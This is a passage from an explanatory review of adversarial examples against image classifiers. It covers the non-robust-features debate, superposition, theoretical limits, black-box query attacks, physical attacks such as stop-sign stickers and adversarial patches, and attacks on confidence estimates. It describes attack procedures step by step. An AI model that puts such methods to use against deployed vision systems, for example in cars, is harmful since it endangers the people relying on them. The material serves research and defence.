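TaFD avoids the compromise by handling different types of attack in different parts of the network. Pixel perturbations mostly alter fine detail, while colour shifts alter an image's broad patterns, so a small classifier can predict the type of attack from the image's spatial frequencies and send the image to the matching part. TaFD's results are more balanced than those of the other two methods, but it scores 12 points lower than RAMP against the L-infinity attack. Because the routing is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, Xie and colleagues substitute a usable one when they attack TaFD, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommended for such defences. An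 attacker might do better by fooling the small classifier into sending the image to the wrong part of the network.

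## The mislabelled-image experiment and why adversarial examples exist

Adversarial training reduces the damage from attacks but does not explain why networks are vulnerable. According to the linearity explanation, the cause lies in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute much of the vulnerability to the training data instead. They argue that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the class. An ordinary network learns to use these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

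### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they measure a feature in two ways:

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

usefulness under attack = average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ

A non-robust feature has positive usefulness, but negative usefulness under attack. For example, suppose an input consists of two independent numbers, each normally distributed around an average that depends on the class, and the attacker can move the input by an L2 distance of at most 0.2.

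| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for the two classes | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.57 | −0.89 |
| Accuracy using only this number | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy using only this number, under attack | 79% | 2% |

The most accurate classifier for unaltered inputs gives the second number forty times the weight of the first. It is right 98.7% of the time on those inputs, but only 9% of the time under attack. Ignoring the second number lowers ordinary accuracy to 84% and raises accuracy under attack to 79%. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem, in which the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between how the data vary and how the attacker's norm measures the size of a change. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on the directions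 where this mismatch is largest.

### Training on mislabelled images

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that look mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and run 100 steps of PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network predict that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a cat might now have the label "deer".
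4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The target class was random in one version and always the next class in the list in the other, so every cat in the second version was labelled "deer". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet, for which the budget was 3, is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes.

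| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version is more informative. Each training image contains two clues to its label. In a cat image labelled "deer", these are the visible cat and the faint perturbation towards "deer". A network that learned from the visible cat would classify an unaltered cat as a deer. If the perturbation exploited only a quirk of the first network, learning it would not help with unaltered images. But the new network classified 43.7% of the unaltered images correctly and gave the next class for only 16.2%. The perturbation towards "deer" must therefore contain something that also occurs in real pictures of deer.

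Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations made on an adversarially trained network. Such small changes rarely fool a network trained this way. This time the new network assigned 5.8% of unaltered images to the correct class and 65.5% to the next class, so it had learned from the visible objects.

The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes in the subset, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58% if the test set has equal numbers of images from each class. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, so random guessing scores 10%.

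Non-robust features would also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

### Filtering the training images

A second experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took a different, randomly chosen image and changed its pixels until the last hidden layer of a robust network responded to the two in nearly the same way. They gave the result the first image's label. Patterns that the robust network ignores still came from the random image, so they no longer predicted the label. Ordinary training on the filtered images gave these accuracies on the original CIFAR-10 test set:

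| Training | Unaltered images | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary, images filtered with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data produced substantial robustness, although much less than adversarial training did. This is evidence that ordinary training is not the only cause of vulnerability. However, the filtering required an already robust network, so it does not reduce the computation needed to obtain one.

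### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on these experiments in August 2019, with replies from the research team. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations also carried traces of robust features. When the labels are random, the visible features start out unrelated to them, so even a slight shift in those features towards the target class leaves a usable cue. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label images using only ten features known to be robust, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on unaltered images. The same method gave 6.8% for the next-class images, which is worse than guessing. Robust features may therefore account for some of the 63.3% accuracy in the random-label experiment, but Goh found no such leakage behind the 43.7% in the next-class experiment.

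Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples without useful features. His attack on a network f also uses ten other networks fᵢ trained on the same task. It pushes f towards the target class t and the others towards the correct class y:

minimise L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

This discourages changes that push networks in general towards predicting "deer". The table compares it with ordinary PGD at an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the budget that Ilyas and colleagues used.

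| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network predicts the target class | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Newly trained network predicts the target class | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Next-class experiment, correct class predicted | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Next-class experiment, next class predicted | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fool the attacked network almost every time, but they don't transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about real images. He also gave a case in which the data contain no fragile patterns. The task is to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A deep network that had almost perfectly memorised 10,000 noisy examples failed on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01. The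 same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that such examples exist. They said they had meant to claim only that fixing the bugs would leave the adversarial examples that exploit useful features, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Nakkiran's results also support the link they had proposed between transfer and useful features, since his examples neither transferred nor exploited useful features.

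Another comment, by Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copied weights could not explain the result, because it held when the two networks had different designs. Copied features could explain it, but that was their own hypothesis. The new network would do well on unaltered images only if the features it had copied were useful there.

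The formal definition of a non-robust feature is less convincing than the experiment. Nakkiran called it vacuous. Under the definition, a robust feature plus a term that is zero on all real images but changes steeply just beside them counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though the added term predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this gap but argued that their experiment rules out such features as the explanation. An attack would change only the added term, so a network trained on the next-class images would learn the visible feature with the wrong label and fail on unaltered images.

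The disagreement continued after 2019. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether features extracted from networks trained on labelled images are useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations and calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

### Superposition

Superposition would explain why such bugs are common. A layer of 100 neurons has room for only 100 perpendicular directions, but thousands of nearly perpendicular ones. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, the features overlap, and a detector for one also responds slightly to the others. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images, where only a few features are active at once.

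An attacker can activate many features together. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap by 0.1 with the direction the network uses for "dog". Changing each of them by 0.01, with the right sign, adds 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 to the dog score, as much as a fully active dog feature would add.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that small networks became more vulnerable to attack as superposition emerged. Gorton and Lewis argued in 2025 that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They also found signs of this reduction in an adversarially trained image classifier, but this is weaker evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples, because adversarial training changes many other things about a network.

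Interference alone would not produce the 43.7% in the mislabelled-image experiment, because the features that overlap with "deer" need not occur in pictures of deer. But the most efficient perturbation towards "deer" would presumably activate the deer feature itself as well as the features that overlap with it. The experiment is therefore compatible with superposition but is not evidence for it.

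### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Several papers from 2018 argue from geometry that any classifier must have adversarial examples, whatever features it uses. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes of points, each spread evenly over one of two concentric spheres. Measuring a point's distance from the centre is enough to classify it perfectly. The networks made no errors on millions of random points, but an attack still found misclassified points close to typical points.

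In high dimensions, even a small region of errors lies close to almost every point. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the points on a sphere of radius 1. Of all error regions of that size, a round cap is on average the furthest from the other points. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 0.045, and a cap containing 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations from the middle. The average distance to an error is therefore at most about 0.10, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles that maximum average distance, to about 0.21.

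Shafahi and colleagues proved similar results for data spread through a cube, such as the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns at least half the cube to classes other than a given one, at least 99.3% of the cube's volume is within L2 distance 1 of those other classes. By comparison, two random CIFAR-sized images are about 22.6 apart. The conclusion applies to real images only if they are not too concentrated. Photographs fill a tiny fraction of the cube, so they could all lie in the remaining 0.7%. An L2 change of 1 can also far exceed an L-infinity budget of 8/255, because it may fall on a single pixel.

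Fawzi and colleagues avoided the first problem by assuming that a smooth generator produces the images from lists of normally distributed numbers. With two equally common classes, at least 95% of these lists are within distance 2 of a list whose image the classifier puts in the other class. A list of 100 numbers is typically at distance 10 from the origin, so this is a fairly small change. How much the image changes depends on the generator.

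These theorems apply to every classifier, including people, so if they guaranteed an imperceptible adversarial example for nearly every photograph, people would misclassify photographs after changes they could not see. Ilyas and colleagues object that researchers have already trained reasonably robust networks on standard datasets. The theorems show that a classifier can have very low error without being robust, but they do not show that photographs meet their assumptions closely enough to make small adversarial changes inevitable.

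### How much data robustness requires

Also in 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples result from too little data. In their model, the classes are two normal distributions in d dimensions. One example can be enough to classify unaltered inputs well, but robust classification takes a number of examples that grows roughly with √d, whatever the learning method.

Suppose an input has 10,000 numbers, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results to get its weights. The attacker can shift every number by 0.5.

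| Training examples | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | About 0% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | About 30% |
| 9 | Over 99.9% | About 99% |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. On an unaltered input, the errors from this noise largely cancel across 10,000 numbers, but an attacker can shift each number to match the noise in its weight, so the errors add up. More examples average the noise away.

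This fits the large gains from extra images on RobustBench. Ilyas and colleagues consider it consistent with their own account, since a network that is prevented from using non-robust features gets less information from each image and so needs more images. But the model does not explain the mislabelled-image result. Noise in the learned weights contains no information about real members of the target class, so a new network could not learn to recognise those members from the noise.

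### The images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. They sample it by gradient ascent from uniform random noise, as they did in their experiment on confidence far from the data.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

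participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give only 1.5, because most of the spread is in one direction. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in a quarter of cases in two dimensions, but in only about one case in a million in 20 dimensions.

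The table gives participation ratios for several networks. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues looked for images whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6 on CLIP's scale.

| Network | Pixel values per image | Images the network accepts | Natural images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
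| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | About 250 | About 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, full-sized images | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more images than people do. If the "cat" region extends through almost all of image space, any picture of a dog should be close to it.

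They illustrate this with a filled ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Each coordinate of a random point has variance 1/12, so the difference between two random points has variance 1/6 per coordinate. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, and each of these adds 1/6. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 510 for a 10-dimensional ellipsoid. For a full-dimensional one, with semi-axes chosen to match the estimated volume of a real perceptual manifold, Salvatore and colleagues report about 50. Their formula gives about 11 for those lengths,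 so it is only a rough approximation there.

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but changes within the 8/255 budget have an L2 norm of at most 1.74. The ellipsoid shows how a region gets closer as the dimension increases, but it does not predict that an attack will succeed at the usual budget.

Salvatore and colleagues then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, which lay further from the noise images. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. In the most robust networks, a few classes produced recognisable pictures. For one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, these classes were horse, dog and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

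### What the correlation does not prove

The sampling method may produce much of the correlation. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's 3,060. An ordinary network becomes confident about a noise image after only a small change, so most of the original noise remains in the sample. A robust network needs larger changes, which leave less of the noise. Lower dimension and greater distance could therefore both arise because a robust network's output is harder to change, which is close to the definition of robustness.

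The 90% threshold is also stricter for some networks than for others. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on test images they classify correctly, while robust ones are typically 60–70% confident, so many natural photographs fall outside a robust network's manifold. The problem is greater for CLIP, because natural photographs score only about 0.3 against a simple caption and the threshold is 0.6. A meaningless string of letters used as a caption gave about the same dimension as real captions, so CLIP's figures are weak evidence about particular concepts.

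The comparison with natural images is also not quite equal, because people would confidently call many images cats besides photographs of cats, including drawings and noisy photographs. If a network's output changes continuously with its input, a small enough change in any direction keeps an accepted image above the threshold, so strictly speaking every such manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over those dimensions. The gap between 3,060 and 10 is still striking, but the first number describes how a search spreads out from noise, while the second describes how photographs vary.

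Robustness can also improve substantially while the dimension stays high. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples still looked like noise. To show that high dimension causes vulnerability, researchers would have to lower the dimension without adversarial training and find that robustness improves.

### Comparisons with people

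People can make similar mistakes when they have very little time to look at an image. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled many different networks and showed the altered photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations made people choose the wrong class more often. Flipping the perturbations upside down weakened the effect, so reduced image quality alone did not cause the errors. This suggests that some of the patterns networks use also affect people's first impressions.

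People with unlimited viewing time can still classify images very differently from robust networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched for images that two of them classified differently with high confidence. An image generator produced the candidates, which kept them object-like, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the generator's inputs until, for instance, one network assigned high confidence to "lion" and the other to "race car". Sixty people then each chose between the two classes for 168 images, giving ten judgments for each of the 1,008 images.

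Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the judgments about images made to target it. An individual's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average for the four networks had to be 50%, because the two networks targeted by each image always disagreed and each human choice matched exactly one of them, but the design did not force all four to score so close to that average. In a simulation, a network that categorised images as people do scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

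Reznik and colleagues avoided this constraint by testing 17 other robust networks from RobustBench on the same images. The networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The search had selected images on which robust networks disagree, so these figures do not measure how often such disagreements occur on ordinary photographs.

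Among the 17 networks, greater robustness was not significantly associated with closer agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues think this is because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training images. The generated images can lie much farther away, where training does not directly set the boundaries between classes.

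## Road signs and commercial systems attacked from outside

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can read a network's weights and set every pixel of its input. Someone trying to fool a passing car can do neither, so they have to work without the network's gradients. Whatever they print or paint also has to fool the network after a camera has photographed it from an unknown distance and angle.

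### Training a surrogate

Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so an attacker can train a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and attack that instead. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do this using only the labels that the target returns:

1. Collect a few inputs from each class and get the target's labels for them.
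2. Train the surrogate on these labelled inputs.
3. For each input, compute the gradient of the surrogate's output for the label the target gave. Make a new input by moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Get the target's labels for the new inputs, add them to the training set, and return to step 2.

The new inputs lie in the directions where the surrogate's output changes fastest, so their labels give more information about the target's decision boundary. Surrogates trained on random noise learned nothing useful.

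The main target was a digit classifier trained by MetaMind, an online service. The attack began with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times, for a total of 6,400 labels. The surrogate trained on this set classified 67.00% of the MNIST test images correctly, which is poor for MNIST. But when Papernot and colleagues altered the test images using the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate, with a budget of 0.3, MetaMind's classifier got 78.72% of them wrong. Starting from 150 real MNIST images raised the error rate to 84.24%. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time.

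The researchers had created the models on these commercial platforms through their own accounts, so nobody depended on the models. In a test by Papernot and colleagues with nine surrogate designs, transfer ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the best surrogate had the same design as the target. They conclude that the surrogate's design has a limited effect on transfer, but the effect seems larger from these figures.

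Doubling the set each round soon requires a large number of labels. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a way to reduce that number by doubling the set for the first few rounds and then adding a fixed number of new inputs per round. With 100 starting inputs, three rounds of doubling and three rounds of 400 additions, the attacker needs 2,000 labels instead of the 6,400 needed for six rounds of doubling.

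### Estimating gradients from scores

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate its gradient directly. Changing one pixel at a time takes too many queries, so the usual method changes all of them at once in random directions u₁ to uₙ:

g ≈ (1 / 2σn) · Σᵢ [ J(x + σuᵢ) − J(x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ

Here J is the attacker's objective and σ is a small step. Directions that raise the objective get a positive weight in the average, and those that lower it get a negative one. The estimate is noisy, but 50 directions take only 100 queries, and an attack can still succeed by taking many rough steps.

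In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues used this approach for targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The attacks succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Estimating a single gradient by changing each input's 268,203 values one at a time would have taken over twenty times as many. Untargeted attacks need far fewer queries. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, averaged fewer than 200 on each of three ImageNet networks. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues put the typical number for recent black-box attacks below 1,000.

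### Searching along the boundary

An attacker who sees only labels can't measure small improvements, because the label stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, therefore starts on the wrong side of the boundary and works back towards the original image:

1. Start with any image that the target assigns to a wrong class.
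2. Repeatedly halve the line between this image and the original until only a tiny gap separates the two labels. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
3. Make small random changes at that point. Average the changes, counting those that give a wrong label as positive and those that give the correct label as negative. The average points roughly away from the correct class.
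4. Take a step in that direction, then return to step 2.

Each round usually finds a boundary point closer to the original image. Such attacks typically use thousands to tens of thousands of queries, but the label-only version of Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attack needed a median of about 2.7 million.

This search ends at an input where two classes are almost exactly tied. An attacker who cannot see output probabilities can therefore find an input on which the model is uncertain, though not necessarily as uncertain as possible.

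### Printing and photographing the image

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether adversarial images survive being printed and photographed. They attacked an ImageNet network with full access to its weights, printed the results on an office printer and photographed them under normal indoor lighting with a phone pointed almost straight at the page. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. The table gives the network's accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that photographing undid.

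| Attack | Unaltered photos | Altered files | Altered photos | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| The same method in small steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Small steps towards the least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The strongest attack on the digital images was the weakest after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which the printer and camera destroy. When they then selected images on which each attack had produced a confident mistake, accuracy on photos of the altered images rose from 60.0% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. A confident mistake on a digital image therefore did not guarantee a mistake on its photo.

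The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that these prints seem to work only with small variations in lighting, distance and angle. In a later repeat with six images and a newer phone, described in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), unmodified attacks did worse because printing destroyed their perturbations. The attacks worked when they computed the loss from the prediction after printing and photographing, but treated that process as having no effect when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used the same method against defences that round pixel values.

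### Optimising over viewing conditions

A physical object has to fool the classifier from many positions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, include these positions in the objective, a method they call Expectation Over Transformation:

maximise over x′: average over t of [ ln p(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Each t is one possible set of viewing conditions, such as a rotation, a distance and a level of lighting. The second term keeps the altered object looking like the original, and λ sets its weight. At each step, the attack draws a random batch of conditions, calculates the camera image for each, and follows the average gradient.

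Suppose one change raises the target's log-probability by 4 from the front but lowers it by 2 from each side, so its average effect over the three views is zero. A change that raises the log-probability by 1 from all three views is better, although it's less effective from the front.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an ImageNet network would classify it as a rifle. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the network predicted "rifle" 82 times, another wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice. It classified a baseball coloured by the same method as espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. These attacks used the network's weights. Athalye and colleagues note that an attack generally has to change the object more to work under a wider range of conditions.

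### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical attack put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised the stickers over photographs of signs taken from different distances and angles, with artificial crops and brightness changes added. They first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, using a penalty to concentrate it in a few places, then restricted it to graffiti-like shapes in those places and added a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

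They tested the stickers on two classifiers they had built, one for US signs and one for German signs with US stop signs added. An attack succeeded if the classifier predicted the speed-limit sign they had chosen. The stationary tests used 15 camera positions, from 5 to 40 feet away. In the moving tests, a phone on a car filmed the sign as the car drove at up to 20 mph.

| Attack | Classifier | Stationary camera | Moving car |
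|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. With the stickers on, the US classifier labeled the stop sign a speed-limit sign from all 15 positions, but at four of them it gave that label a probability below 0.5. At one, the probability was 0.37, against 0.31 for the stop sign. A system that ignored predictions below 0.5 would have rejected these four.

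Eykholt and colleagues also used the classifiers' weights and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped semi-randomly instead, the success rates averaged 70% and 60%. These tests didn't cover finding the sign in the scene, which a car has to do before classifying it.

### A patch for any scene

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be inconspicuous. They optimised one circular sticker over many background images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that an attacker can use it in a scene they have never seen. A network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was placed beside the banana.

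The patch attack works because an image classifier has to choose one label for a picture that may contain several objects. To test transfer, Brown and colleagues trained the patch on four networks and applied it to a fifth, inserting it digitally at random positions in 400 images for each patch size. The patch was far more effective than a picture of a real toaster, but it had to be much larger than a perturbation made for one known image. A printed patch also had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

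### Tests on commercial cars

The 2019 paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to the model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examines how general such results are by testing four 2023 and 2024 car models from popular US brands.

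The researchers tested three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues' method, each of which had transferred between research models. They used two surrogate detectors to design stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, then drove past the signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. Only two of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car worked, and both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

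Wang and colleagues suggest that one major reason is memory. They placed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, and waited up to a minute before driving past where it had been. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must work the whole time the car could detect the sign, while a fake sign needs to be detected only once.

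Suppose the car has m separate chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds with probability x each time. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.8 and m = 5, an attack has a 33% chance of working in all five frames, as hiding a sign requires, and a 99.97% chance of working in at least one. The formulas treat frames as independent, but an attack that works in one frame is more likely to work in the next, so the true chance of hiding a sign is probably higher than 33%. On research detectors, Eykholt and colleagues' method hid a stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%, which fell to 6.6% when Wang and colleagues accounted for the detector's memory of earlier frames.

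Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that failed to see the stop signs had it. The car makers' models may be too different from the surrogates. Wang and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers may tune detection differently for different signs. Maps are an unlikely explanation, because no map contains temporary signs on a rooftop.

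The tests cover a narrow range of conditions. Each combination had three runs, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues say that their results apply to at least 33.2% of such systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is the combined market share of five brands, so it assumes that every car of a brand has the same system as the single model tested. Wang and colleagues didn't test fake signs on the cars, although their formula suggests that these would be more effective.

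### Compression and robots

Images often go through compression before they reach a classifier. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, JPEG compression, blur and noise could undo as much as 80% to 90% of iterative attacks. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, instead attacked images that had already been compressed. On CIFAR-100, the fast gradient sign method reduced one network's accuracy to 23.4% on ordinary images and 8.5% on compressed ones.

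Evans and colleagues argue that compression discards information and leaves the image closer to a decision boundary. The size of the effect is uncertain because, although they say the budgets were identical, their default settings give PGD 5 steps and a budget of 2/255 on ordinary images, and 10 steps and about 5/255 on compressed ones. Their mathematical argument also reverses an inequality. A bound on how quickly the network's output can change guarantees a minimum safe distance from the boundary, but they present it as a maximum. The attacker also has to alter the image after compression, which someone holding a printed sign can't do.

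*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a robot's mistake in perception can spread to its reasoning, planning and action. The cars' memory can spread a mistake in this way by preserving a brief sighting of a fake sign, but it can also correct a brief failure to see a real one. Evidence about outside attacks on robots is also limited. Of the 29 attacks on machine vision that the paper lists, only six are both physical and black-box, and three of those were tested in simulators.

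### Attacks outside research

There appears to be no documented case of anyone outside research using a computed perturbation to make a car misread a road sign. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a misread sign may leave no trace. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can more simply knock it over or cover it, which also affects human drivers. Evading classifiers without computing gradients is common, and spammers have done it for more than twenty years.

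### What developers must do

The NIST taxonomy is voluntary and sets no minimum level of robustness. It identifies three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. All three usually protect against changes that are small under a given norm, so they offer little assurance against a large sticker.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand or how often it may fail.

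These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 doesn't apply directly to road-sign recognition in cars, because the Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. But the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

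## ImageNet classifiers made unsure of their correct answers

Many systems use a classifier's confidence as well as its label. A lender might approve a loan only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay, and a hospital might send a doctor the scans its model is unsure about. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that makes a classifier less confident in its correct answers and more confident in its wrong ones. The attack doesn't change any labels, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice it.

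### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

A selective classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and leaves the rest to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If more confident answers are more often correct, raising the threshold lowers both. The risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage.

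Suppose a classifier labels four images. Three labels are correct, with confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, and one is wrong, with a confidence of 0.60. An attack changes the confidences to 0.70, 0.65, 0.62 and 0.80 without changing any label.

| Images answered | Coverage | Risk before the attack | Risk after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most confident one | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| The most confident two | 50% | 0% | 50% |
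| The most confident three | 75% | 0% | 33% |
| All four | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Average | | 6% | 52% |

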